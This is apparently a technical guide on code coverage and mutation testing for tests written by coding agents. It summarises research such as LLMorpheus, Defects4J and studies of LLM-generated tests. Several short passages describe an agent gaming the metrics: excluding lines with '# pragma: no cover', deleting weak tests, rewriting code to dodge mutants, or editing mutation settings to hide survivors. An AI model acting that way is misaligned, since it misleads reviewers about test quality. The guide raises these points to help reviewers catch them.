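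Subtracting the mutation score from statement coverage gives a gap whose sign suggests how to improve the tests. For the code that verifies Bitcoin transactions, Jain and colleagues report 98.7% statement coverage and a mutation score of about 76%. The gap of roughly 23 points suggests that the tests need stronger checks. For similar code in Algorand, another cryptocurrency, coverage was 90% and the mutation score was 99.7%. That gap, about minus 10 points, suggests that the tests need to reach more code. Coverage alone would rank Bitcoin's tests higher than Algorand's.

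The same study sampled files from 45 Java projects. The gap between coverage and mutation score had a standard deviation of about 5 points in files with less than 25% coverage and about 29 points in files with more than 75%, so high coverage is a poor predictor of mutation score. The researchers then read the 26 files with more than 80% coverage and a mutation score below 20%. Nineteen lacked assertions that they should have had. The other seven were false alarms, caused by things like changes to log messages.

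The gap can also show how useful a new test is. In a Java database library, one added test raised a file's coverage from 88.6% to 99.6%, but the covered oracle gap widened from 47.5 to 51.6 points because the test followed only the path on which nothing goes wrong. In another project, new tests for failure cases raised the mutation score from 63.9% to 72.2% but coverage only from 97.5% to 97.6%, so a team working to a coverage target would have had more reason to add the first test than these.

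The gap between line coverage and mutation score is larger for some agents' tests than for people's, but not for all. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports average line coverage of 90.5% and an average mutation score of 75.2% for Claude, a gap of about 15 points. For human authors, the averages were 73.0% and 56.6%, a gap of about 16 points. The gaps for Cursor and Codex were 23 and 21 points.

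Calculating the mutation score takes almost all of the computing time. The Java study took about 38 days of machine time, even with at most 100 changes per file. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, advises teams to limit mutation testing to particular packages or recently changed code.

### Using coverage in a pipeline

The useful output of a coverage tool is its list of lines that did not run. For each changed line on the list, someone should write a test that reaches it, delete it if nothing can reach it, or record why it can stay untested. Error handling is a good place to start because agents often leave it out of their tests. An agent can do much of this work if it is given the line numbers instead of a target percentage. Once a test has been added, deliberately breaking the line will show whether the test checks what the line does or only runs it.

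A coverage threshold makes sense as a minimum. A February 2026 post on the software design blog ploeh calls coverage useless as a target but reasonable as a minimum for generated tests, because they take little effort to produce. The minimum works best when applied to changed lines. A pull request that falls below it needs more tests or an explanation. Meeting it rules out only the most obvious gap, since even a minimum of 80% lets ten lines of a 50-line change through untested, and those may well be the error handling.

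A merge should not depend on the coverage percentage alone. Suite A would meet any threshold for statement or branch coverage despite its weak tests. A project-wide threshold can also block a sound change. If tests run 80 of 100 lines and an agent removes 20 duplicated lines that were all covered, coverage falls from 80% to 75%, although the remaining code is tested as well as before.

An agent can also raise the coverage figure without writing a test. In Python, the comment `# pragma: no cover` excludes a line from the usual coverage tool's calculation, and a configuration file can exclude whole folders. Any exclusion in an agent's pull request deserves as much scrutiny as an uncovered line.

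## Mutation testing step by step

The mutation score comes from *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each copy is a *mutant*. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise the mutant *survives*. The survivors are often more useful than the score, because each one is a specific code change that makes no test fail.

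### Origin and assumptions

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971 and published the idea with Richard DeMillo and Fred Sayward in 1978. Real faults can be much bigger than a swapped symbol, but the method relies on tests that catch small changes also catching real faults. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) gives the two assumptions behind this. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that most faulty programs are nearly correct. The *coupling effect* is that a test strong enough to catch a simple fault should also catch more complex ones.

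Suppose a model misreads the discount in `price` as 10% and writes `return total * 0.9`. The test `price(150, True) == 140` would catch a change from minus to plus, and it also catches this fault, because the function returns 135. But coupling is only a tendency. A test with a total of 100 would also catch the plus sign but miss the 10% fault, because 10% of 100 equals the correct discount of 10.

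The usual mutation tools do not imitate some faults, and Tip and colleagues give the example of a call to the wrong method. The tools also cannot imitate missing code. If members should get no discount on gift cards and the function ignores gift cards, there is no line for a tool to change.

The competent programmer hypothesis is also an assumption about human programmers. A language model can write tidy code that solves a slightly different problem from the one it was given, and that code may differ from a correct solution by more than any one-symbol change. Researchers therefore need to measure whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults.

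### The procedure

All tests must pass on the original code before the tool changes anything. A test that already fails would fail on most mutants too, and the tool would count those mutants as killed. A flaky test, which sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the change, kills mutants at random. Mutation testing also treats the current code as correct. If the code calculates a wrong price and the tests expect that price, they will kill a mutant that happens to correct it.

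The tool then generates mutants by applying a fixed set of rules called *mutation operators*. Typical operators swap one arithmetic or comparison symbol for another, change a constant, replace a condition with true or false, or delete a statement. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, has 29 operators. Similar tools include StrykerJS for JavaScript and mutmut for Python.

For each mutant, the tool only needs to run the tests that execute the changed line, and it can stop at the first failure. These runs belong in a container without credentials or valuable files. Tip and colleagues had to drop a library for file operations because its mutants were corrupting files on their machine.

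Each mutant ends up with one of these results:

| Result | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | At least one test failed | Nothing |
| Survived | Tests ran the changed line and all passed | Read the mutant |
| Not covered | No test ran the changed line | Write a test that reaches it |
| Timed out | The tests ran much longer than on the original | Investigate if there are many |
| Invalid | The mutant did not compile or load | Ignore it |

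StrykerJS counts a time-out as a detection. That is reasonable when a mutation has made a loop endless, but it can inflate the score. In one of Tip and colleagues' runs on zip-a-folder, a small library for compressing folders, 74 of 100 mutants timed out and 3 survived, for a score of 97%. In another run, 6 of 87 timed out and 33 survived, for a score of 62%. The runs used different mutants, but the difference in time-outs is so large that many of the 74 probably came from the test environment.

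The last step is to read the surviving mutants and find out why the tests didn't detect them. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for 96 surviving PIT mutants from Java programs. Three behaved like the original code. Of the others, 46% were in code that no test executed, 29% ran without changing the program's state, and 25% changed the state without making any test fail. These reasons correspond to the RIPR conditions for revealing a fault. Code that no test executes needs a test that reaches it. A mutant that leaves the state unchanged needs a test with a different input. If the state changes and no test fails, an assertion is usually missing or too weak.

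### Six mutants of the price function

Suite A only checks that `price` returns something other than `None`. Suite B makes the same two calls but compares exact values, and Suite C adds two more calls:

```
# Suite B
assert price(150, True) == 140
assert price(50, False) == 50

# Suite C: the two lines above, plus
assert price(100, True) == 90
assert price(150, False) == 150
```

The table shows how the suites perform against six mutants. The last column gives a call whose result differs between the mutant and the original.

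| Change | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C | Revealing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Survives | Survives | Killed | `price(150, False)` |
| `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | Survives | Survives | Killed | `price(100, True)` |
| `-` becomes `+` | Survives | Killed | Killed | `price(150, True)` |
| `10` becomes `11` | Survives | Killed | Killed | `price(150, True)` |
| `100` becomes `101` | Survives | Survives | Killed | `price(100, True)` |
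| Final `return total` becomes `return None` | Killed | Killed | Killed | `price(50, False)` |
| **Score** | **1 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **6 of 6** | |

Suite A already makes the call that reveals the plus sign and the 11, so a better assertion is enough to kill both mutants. The three mutants that survive Suite B return the right answer for both of its calls, so no assertion on those results could expose them. Suite C kills them by testing a purchase of exactly 100 and a large purchase by a non-member. All three suites have 100% statement and branch coverage, so coverage does not reflect these differences.

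Suite C scores 6 out of 6 but can still miss a wrong price. If the first line of the function were `if member:`, every member would get the discount, even on a purchase of 20, and Suite C would still pass. None of the six mutants makes that change. Condition coverage does reveal this gap, because Suite C never makes `total >= 100` false. Adding the test `price(99, True) == 99` would catch this fault, as well as a threshold that is one too low.

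### Equivalent mutants

If totals are always whole numbers, changing `total >= 100` to `total > 99` has no effect on the program's behavior, so no test can detect the change. The changed program is called an *equivalent mutant*. If totals can include cents, the same change is a fault, because a member who spends 99.50 now gets the discount. Whether the mutant is equivalent depends on which inputs are allowed, which the function's code does not specify.

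No program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, so someone often has to work it out from the surrounding code. Wang and colleagues had two people check 577 mutants that had passed the tests, which took each of them about thirteen hours, or a little over a minute per mutant. Some needed careful reading. If a mutant replaces a number with a call to an inherited method, for example, the reader has to find that method in another file and check whether it always returns the same number.

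Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. Wang and colleagues found only 1 in a sample of 97 mutants from PIT and 2 in a sample of 96 from Major, another Java tool. Language models can help filter out equivalent mutants. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) tested ten of them on mutants of 19 Java programs, and they did significantly better than earlier techniques. But a model that wrongly labels a mutant as equivalent can hide a real gap in the tests.

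As a test suite improves, equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors. If 50 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, a weak suite that kills 475 of the other 950 leaves 525 survivors, about 10% of them equivalent. A strong suite that kills 900 leaves 100 survivors, and half are equivalent, so someone reading them will waste half of the effort.

This makes a score of 100% a poor target. In the example, the best possible score is 95%, and nobody knows that number in advance. An agent that has to kill every mutant may also write bad tests, such as ones that assert the exact wording of log messages, or rewrite sound code so that the tool stops producing a mutant that is hard to kill. For each surviving mutant in important code, it makes more sense to require either a new test or a short note on why the change does not matter.

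### Raw and normalized scores

The *raw* score divides the number of killed mutants by all valid mutants. The *normalized* score divides it by only those mutants that the tests execute:

$$\text{raw} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{all mutants}} \qquad \text{normalized} = \frac{\text{killed}}{\text{mutants the tests execute}}$$

Suite A executes the lines of all six mutants, so both of its scores are 17%. Deleting its first test leaves only the call `price(50, False)`, which never reaches `return total - 10`, so the two mutants on that line drop out of the normalized score. The raw score stays at 1 in 6, but the normalized score rises to 1 in 4, or 25%. An agent could also raise a normalized score by deleting a weak test. The normalized score is useful for judging how well tests check the code they run, but it should always appear next to coverage or the raw score.

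Scores from different tools are not comparable. In principle, equivalent mutants should be excluded from the calculation, but Wang and colleagues included them because there were few and finding them all was impossible. The choice of mutants affects the score even more. The tests of node-jsonfile, a library for reading and writing JSON files, scored 92% on StrykerJS's own mutants and 69% on mutants from a language model. To track its score over time, a team should keep the tool, its version and its settings fixed.

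An unexpectedly low score can also mean something is wrong with the setup. In the same study, the JavaScript library q had 89.5% statement coverage but a mutation score of only 12%. Its tests may be that weak, but it would be worth breaking a central function by hand and confirming that the tool reports a kill before writing hundreds of new tests.

### Making it cheaper

Every mutant needs its own test run. StrykerJS took almost two hours to test 1,058 mutants of q, a package of about 2,100 lines, and about ten hours for another package. That is too slow to run on every pull request when an agent opens several a day.

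Mutating only the lines that a pull request changes usually saves the most computation. Wang and colleagues found that PIT generates about 1.15 mutants per line. At that rate, a 10,000-line project has about 11,500 mutants, while a 40-line change has 46. However, a pull request that changes only tests produces no mutants, so the tool can't detect that an agent has removed assertions without touching the code under test. For those pull requests, the tool should mutate the code that the edited tests execute.

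Random sampling works well for estimating a mutation score. Even for a very large program, about 96 mutants are enough to put the estimate within 10 percentage points of the full score with 95% confidence, and 384 are enough for 5 points. Sampling is less suitable for finding gaps in the tests, because any mutant left out of the sample could have been the one that revealed a gap.

Another option is to allow one mutant per line, which would give `price` three mutants instead of six. Suite B misses all three mutants on the `if` line, so whichever one the tool picks will survive and show the developer that the line needs more testing. But if the tool picks the change from `and` to `or`, a developer could kill that mutant with `price(150, False)` and never test a total of exactly 100.

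The coarsest approach deletes a function's whole body, so that the function does nothing or returns a fixed value. This needs only one or two mutants per function, and a surviving mutant is hard to dismiss, because the tests pass even though the function no longer does its job. But killing such a mutant proves little, since even Suite A would kill an empty version of `price`.

### How Google uses it in code review

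Google's main code repository has about two billion lines, and its test systems run more than 500 million tests a day, so testing every possible mutant is infeasible. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google's system mutates only the lines that a change touches and shows a selection of the surviving mutants during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) adds that the system generates one mutant per line and supports ten languages. Projects choose whether to use it, and both the author of the change and its reviewers see the surviving mutants.

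*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* evaluates a mutation testing system on almost 17 million mutants in 760,000 changes, or about 22 per change. The system showed developers 2 million of these mutants, fewer than three per change. It favours mutants similar to those that developers found useful in the past and suppresses those unlikely to lead to a worthwhile test.

Google does not use a mutation score to measure how effective its tests are. *Sentinel* (2021), a paper on reducing the number of mutants, explains that this is because a score relies on all possible mutants, and Google generates only a limited selection. Developers get a few specific questions about their change instead of a percentage to improve.

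*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites an average usefulness rate of 75% for Google's mutants. It also notes that nobody had reported how often a mutant led a developer to write or change a test. Developers may agree that a mutant is useful without acting on it.

### Mutants written by language models

Fixed mutation operators miss some ordinary mistakes. In 2022, a user reported that zip-a-folder asked for write access to folders that it only needed to read. StrykerJS has no rule that would swap one kind of access for another in the line that requests access, and adding rules for every plausible mix-up would produce far too many mutants. A language model can suggest the few mistakes that a programmer might make.

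Tip and colleagues' tool, LLMorpheus, replaces one piece of code, such as the condition of an `if` or an argument in a function call, with the word "PLACEHOLDER". It then shows a model the surrounding code and the original piece, and asks for three faulty replacements that would change the program's behaviour. For the condition in `price`, a model might suggest `total >= 100`, which gives the discount to everyone who spends at least 100. On the faulty line in zip-a-folder, LLMorpheus replaced read access with write access.

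Models do not always follow instructions, so the suggestions need filtering. In the main experiment, on 13 JavaScript packages, the model CodeLlama made 9,967 suggestions. The tool discarded the 29% that were not valid code, the 1.6% that were identical to the original and the 2.1% that were repeats. That left 6,712 mutants, of which 47% survived the packages' tests. StrykerJS's own operators produced 4,969 mutants, of which 39% survived.

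A syntax check cannot recognise an equivalent mutant, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so two of the researchers examined samples of the survivors by hand. They judged 20% of LLMorpheus's sampled survivors to be equivalent, compared with 1% of StrykerJS's. Many of the equivalent mutants only reworded a check for a missing value or passed an extra argument that the function ignored. In the LLMorpheus sample, 78% of the survivors changed the program's behaviour. Using the model for all 13 packages cost at most $3.62.

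Another drawback is that the mutants can change from run to run. With GPT-4o mini on its least random setting, only 28% to 59% of the mutants appeared in all five runs, depending on the package. To check that new tests have closed a gap, developers should therefore save the mutants and run the new tests against the same ones. LLMorpheus already writes them to a file.

The LLMorpheus study looked at only four known bugs. For three of them, the tool produced a mutant that matched the bug or caused the same test failures. The fourth bug affected two lines, and a mutant matched half of it. Wang and colleagues used 851 real Java bugs. They mutated the corrected code and counted a bug as detected if the tests that expose the bug also killed at least one mutant. This measures how closely the mutants imitate real bugs, not how many bugs a test suite would catch.

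| Source of mutants | Real bugs detected | Mutants that compile | Equivalent mutants in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 100% | 1 of 97 |
| Major | 66.9% | 97% | 2 of 96 |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 68.1% | 3 of 96 |
| Wang and colleagues' prompt with DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 77.6% | 6 of 96 |

The best prompt gave the model the method to mutate and six examples of real bugs from another collection. With this prompt, the model detected 91.1% of the bugs using about 34,000 mutants, while PIT generated about 341,000. StarChat, the weakest model in the study, detected only 38.5% with the same prompt. Major came close to LLMorpheus without using a language model, so using one does not guarantee much of an advantage.

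Most of these bugs were public long before the models were trained, so a model might have remembered them. To check, the researchers included 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With their prompt, GPT-4o's mutants detected 208 of these (85%), while Major's detected 138 (56%), so memory cannot explain the whole advantage. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably suggest fewer mutants that do not compile.

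### Mutants designed to get past the tests

A model can also read the tests first and look for a fault that they would miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, call this *test-aware* mutation. They gave a model a task description, a correct solution and a few tests, and asked it for one subtle fault that would pass all the tests. For Suite C, a good answer would be the version of `price` that gives the discount to every member.

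The tasks were short Python problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. Both have an extended version with many more tests, which the model did not see. A mutant that passed the original tests but failed a test in the extended version counted as a verified fault, so nobody had to check by hand that it behaved differently from the original program. The figures are for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for mutmut.

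| Method | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the tests | 88% of mutants | 79% of mutants |
| Model that did not see the tests | 12% | 23% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The gap between mutmut and the model is smaller in the number of verified faults than in the percentage of mutants that were verified faults. mutmut makes every change its rules allow, so it generated 2,841 mutants for HumanEval, and 126 of them were verified faults. The model made one mutant for each of the 164 tasks, and 144 were verified faults. But the model's faults came from 144 different tasks, while several of mutmut's may have come from the same one. mutmut took 54 seconds of running time per verified fault on HumanEval, and a smaller model, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, took 37.

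Wang and colleagues had also tried adding the tests to their prompt, and their results got slightly worse. This may be because they only included the tests as background, whereas Kiele and colleagues told the model to produce faults that the tests would miss. The choice of model matters too. GPT 4.1 Mini produced verified faults for only 32% of the HumanEval tasks, even when given the tests.

Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants also passed the extended tests. One of the researchers read them all and classified 49 as real faults, 9 as equivalent, and 7 as dependent on behaviour that the task description had left unclear. The 88% and 79% are therefore probably too low.

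Test-aware mutants cannot give a meaningful mutation score, because the model picks changes that the tests will miss. The experiment also used small, self-contained functions with about three to eight original tests each. Real projects have larger test suites and no extended tests to confirm a fault, so a person would have to judge whether each surviving mutant is faulty.

### Mutants from misunderstood descriptions

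*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) generates mutants by translating code into English and back. A model describes what a function does, then writes a new function from the description alone. This loses details, so the new function may behave differently. In the paper's example, the original code checks for certain punctuation marks at the start of a comment. The description does not list the marks, so the new code checks for different ones. This resembles the mistake a programmer or coding agent makes after misreading a specification.

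The researchers tested the idea on 40 Python methods with real bugs. Starting with no tests, they repeatedly picked a mutant at random and added a test that killed it, noting when a test first exposed the real bug. With 4 tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants detected about 4.3 times as many bugs as those chosen using mutants from fixed operators. With 30 tests, the ratio fell to 1.7.

With more tests, fixed operators overtook round-trip mutants. Tests targeting round-trip mutants levelled off at 44.6% of the bugs after about 42 tests, because no mutants were left that another test could kill. Tests targeting fixed-operator mutants reached 74.5% after about 60. The experiment was small and used only ten round-trip mutants per method, so using more might have raised the 44.6% limit. On this evidence, round-trip mutants are a good choice when there is time for only a few new tests, and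 fixed operators are better for thorough testing.

### Using mutation tools with a coding agent

Kiele and colleagues suggest running a test-aware model on each pull request to read the changed code and its tests and propose mutants for the developer to consider. They did not try this in a real project. For now, it is safer to start with an ordinary tool that applies fixed operators to only the changed lines, and to have a language model add a few mutants for the most important functions.

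As with coverage, the results should come from the tool's own report, not from the agent's summary. The agent can use the list of survivors to write better tests, but it should not be able to edit the mutation settings, because it could remove survivors from the report just by excluding a file. It also makes sense to generate the mutants with a different model from the one that wrote the code and tests. A model that missed the case of a purchase of exactly 100 when writing `price` may well miss it again when generating mutants.

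## Whether coverage and mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

A high coverage or mutation score is useful only if test suites with high scores detect more of the faults that occur in real development. Researchers test this by reintroducing faults from a project's history, and a team can do the same with its own code.

### Replaying a past fault

Running a new test on the code before and after a bug fix shows whether the test catches the fault. The same comparison shows whether a whole test suite detects a past fault, which counts as detected only if at least one test fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. In this example, the faulty version of `price` has `>` and the fixed version has `>=`.

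| Test | Fixed version | Faulty version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price(100, True) == 90` | Passes | Fails | Detects the fault |
| `price(150, True) == 140` | Passes | Passes | Misses the fault |
| `price(150, True) == 135` | Fails | Fails | Expects a value that was never right |
| `price(100, True) == 100` | Fails | Passes | Expects the faulty behaviour |

The run on the fixed version matters because generated tests are often wrong. Without it, the third test would count as a detection, even though it would also fail on correct code. A model that wrote only wrong tests would seem to have a perfect detection rate.

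### Defects4J

Collecting real faults that still run takes a lot of work, and researchers had commonly used mutants or hand-made faults instead. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) therefore presented *Defects4J*, a database of real, runnable faults for Java. Many studies of test generation now use it.

The first version came from five open-source projects. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used a script to find 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of these, 836 compiled both before and after the fix, and 437 had a test that failed before the fix because of the fault and passed afterwards. Developers often mix a fix with other work, so the researchers read each change and separated the fix from new features and tidying. That left 357 faults. They created each faulty version by undoing only the fix in the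 fixed code, so the fix is the only difference between the two versions.

Version 3.0 has 854 faults from 17 projects.

### Reverting fixes in another repository

The same method works on any project with a version history. These commands bring back one old fault in `price`:

```
git revert --no-commit a1b2c3d     # undo one old fix
git checkout HEAD -- tests/        # but keep today's tests
pytest -k "not test_boundary"      # leave out the fix's own test
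git reset --hard                   # clean up before the next fix
```

Here, `a1b2c3d` is the commit that changed `>` to `>=`, and `test_boundary` is the test that came with it. That test must be left out because it was written to catch this fault. The remaining tests must pass before the revert, and any failure afterwards should come from the old fault and not from another problem, such as a missing function. The last command discards uncommitted work, so these commands should be run in a separate copy of the repository. If the surrounding code has changed too much for a clean revert, you can check out the commit that contains the fix and undo the fix there.

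The measurement should use the current test suite or one that a model has just generated. The suite from the day before the fix would detect almost nothing, because those tests had already missed the fault. A model that generates tests should not have access to the version history, which contains the fix.

Reverting 30 fixes one at a time gives only a rough detection rate. If the suite detects 18 of the 30 restored faults, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%.

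### What a sample of fixed faults leaves out

The repository history contains only faults that somebody found and fixed. A wrong price that no customer ever complained about, for example, is missing from the sample. Such omissions may make the detection rate look too high, because the faults that nobody notices are probably hard to detect. Faults that the tests caught before anyone committed the code are also missing, which has the opposite effect. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, acknowledge that faults from repositories may not represent those caught before commit.

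Defects4J covers an even narrower range of faults. It includes a fault only if a developer marked the change as a fix and an automated test could reproduce the fault reliably, so it is unlikely to contain faults that depend on timing. Just and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a developer's experience affected whether a fix was linked to its bug report, but the type of fault apparently did not.

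The original 357 faults are also human mistakes from before coding agents existed. A team that has been merging agents' code for a year could revert fixes to that code, which would better show how well its tests detect the faults that agents introduce. Using private code also reduces the risk that a model saw the faults and their tests during training.

### Coverage and the size of the suite

The best-known study of coverage used mutants instead of real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The suites ranged from 3 to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites for each size and program. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

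To compare the two, they used Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two measures put a pair of suites in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

When τ = 0.8, the suite with higher coverage also kills more mutants in 90% of pairs, compared with 50% when τ = 0. Studies in this area usually describe values of τ below 0.4 as weak, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate and anything higher as strong.

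The correlation (τ) between statement coverage and the raw mutation score was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five programs when suites of all sizes were mixed. But the correlation always fell when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests. In Joda-Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for the raw score, depending on the suite size and type of coverage.

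The reason is that suite size is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both coverage and fault detection. Suppose one test in a pool of 100 exposes a fault, and all the tests run about the same amount of code. A random suite of 10 tests has a 10% chance of containing that test, and a random suite of 50 has a 50% chance. The suite of 50 will normally have higher coverage too. Coverage therefore seems to predict detection when suites of both sizes are compared, but it doesn't predict detection among suites of 50 tests.

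The extra tests are still useful, since a test that reaches new code makes the suite both larger and better. But much of what coverage measures may be the number of tests, so treating it as a separate measure of quality is a problem. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is good for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

One weakness of the study is that it treated every mutant the full suite missed as equivalent. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, some of which may have been faults that better tests would catch.

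### Mutants and real faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the mutation score might be a better measure than coverage. Just and colleagues provided evidence for this, using the 357 Defects4J faults and about 230,000 mutants. They first compared pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, adding that test should raise the mutation score. It rose in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), whereas statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). The mutation score rose in 153 of the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same.

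For 73% of the faults, at least one test that exposed the fault also killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed. For roughly another 10%, the researchers thought that better mutation operators would have produced such a mutant. One example is an operator that swaps two arguments of the same type. The remaining 17% had no suitable operator. More than half of those faults were wrong algorithms, where the fix was to rewrite or modify the method. Others were subtler:

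```
if (u * v == 0)              // faulty
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))    // fixed
```

The two lines look equivalent but differ when the product of two large integers overflows to zero. A suite can kill every mutant of the first line without testing such a pair.

In AI-written code, the most worrying group of faults is wrong algorithms, since models can misunderstand a task. A high mutation score is weak evidence that code is free of these faults, though the study doesn't show how often models make them.

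Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites with three older tools that don't use language models. They compared the suites that detected a fault with those that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. Mutation score also correlated more strongly with detection than statement coverage did in four of the five projects. The study controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests.

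Papadakis and colleagues did control for suite size, using 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 from CoREBench, a collection of faults in four C programs. They combined the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites from the pool for each fault and size. Most correlations between mutation score and detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites of different sizes were analyzed together, much as in the earlier study. They fell to roughly between 0.05 and 0.20 when size was held fixed.

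However, the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores detected more faults than random suites of the same size. Among the faults where the difference was statistically significant, the chance of detection was on average 11 percentage points higher in Defects4J and 46 points higher in CoREBench. The improvement was not significant for 93 of the 231 Defects4J faults. So a very high score can be worth reaching, even if a rise from 50% to 60% might mean little.

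In the same study, only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault, meaning that much the same suites detected both. For half of the faults, at least one mutant was a very close match, but the mutation score gives that mutant the same weight as hundreds of irrelevant ones, which is why the overall correlation is so low. Any surviving mutant may be the close match, so there is good reason to read them one by one. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later proposed a method called *probabilistic coupling* for assessing how well a set of goals, such as killing certain mutants, represents a particular fault.

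### Tests written by language models

All of this evidence comes from tests written by people or older tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analyses on tests written by 11 language models in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026). They ran two of the models both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 13 settings. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and all were released in 2025 or earlier.

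The researchers selected 318 methods from all 17 projects in Defects4J. Each method had contained a fault and existed both before and after the fix. They asked every model to write unit tests for each method twice, once from the fixed version and once from the faulty version. The prompt included the method's code and some context, such as the fields and constructors of its class. The models produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests, or about 12 per suite. To count detections, the researchers ran every suite on both versions.

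For the tests written from fixed code, the researchers averaged each model's scores over all methods and compared the averages with the share of faults that the model's tests detected. The table gives Pearson's *r*, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they show no linear trend. The last three columns use only 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests from each suite.

| Measure, averaged over methods | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
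|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

(Modified condition coverage is a strict measure related to MC/DC.)

Models with higher branch coverage or a higher raw mutation score tended to detect more real faults. Suite size doesn't explain this, because the correlations stayed fairly strong when every suite had the same number of tests. The number of tests was only weakly related to detection. Zhao and colleagues think that relation was weak because a model writes as many tests as each method seems to need. In the older studies, researchers set the suite size by drawing tests from a large pool, and a bigger draw nearly always included a greater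 number of useful tests.

Branch coverage predicted the detection of real faults as well as the raw mutation score did, which is surprising because coverage takes much less computation to measure. The normalized mutation score did worse, perhaps because it doesn't penalize a model for leaving code untested.

The figures in the table give every method equal weight. Pooling all the branches or mutants instead, which can let a few large methods dominate, lowered the correlation to 0.54 for branch coverage and 0.62 for the raw mutation score.

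A correlation of 0.86 from 13 data points is not very precise. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96, but this is too narrow because the points are not independent. Four of them come from two models, and several others come from the same companies. The 0.86 is also the highest of several correlations that the researchers calculated. Kendall's τ was 0.76 for both measures, so each would put roughly one pair of models in eight in the wrong order.

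### Weak correlations within a model

Within a single model, however, coverage and mutation scores are weak predictors of fault detection. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of 100 methods and checked whether a model's tests detected more faults in the groups where its coverage was higher. The correlations were mostly below 0.2. Correlations for mutation scores were also weak in every model.

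Because the groups are random, their averages should correlate about as strongly as the figures for individual methods do. At *r* = 0.2, coverage accounts for only 4% of the variation in whether a model's tests detect the fault in a method. If Claude's tests cover every branch of one method and 70% of another's, the difference is almost no help in predicting which fault they will catch. Detection probably depends much more on the faults themselves, since some make a method crash on ordinary input while others need one unusual value.

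This also explains why the correlation between models can be so much higher. Every model was tested on the same faults, and averaging over hundreds of methods cancels out most of the luck, so a small but consistent advantage in thoroughness becomes visible.

The study did not have a model write two suites for the same method, so it doesn't directly test whether the one with the higher score detects more real faults. But the weak correlations within models, together with the 2018 results, give little reason to trust a small difference, such as a rise in branch coverage from 82% to 86% after an agent rewrites its tests.

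### When the code was faulty from the start

Everything so far assumes that the model saw correct code when it wrote the tests. That is reasonable for *regression tests*, which protect working code from later changes, but not when an agent has just written the code, because nobody knows yet whether it is correct.

For tests written from the faulty versions, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection, both within and between models. Models often copy the faulty behaviour into the expected values, so tests that run more of the code can just contain more of these errors.

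Mutation testing can't produce a score in this situation, because it needs a suite that passes on the original code. If `price` has the `>` fault, the test `price(100, True) == 90` fails before the tool makes any mutants. To continue, someone would have to remove that test, which is the only one that detects the fault. The remaining tests might still get an excellent score.

A high score on tests that an agent wrote for its own new code is therefore no evidence that the code is correct. At best, it suggests that the tests will fail if somebody changes the code's behaviour later.

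### Choosing a model or a suite

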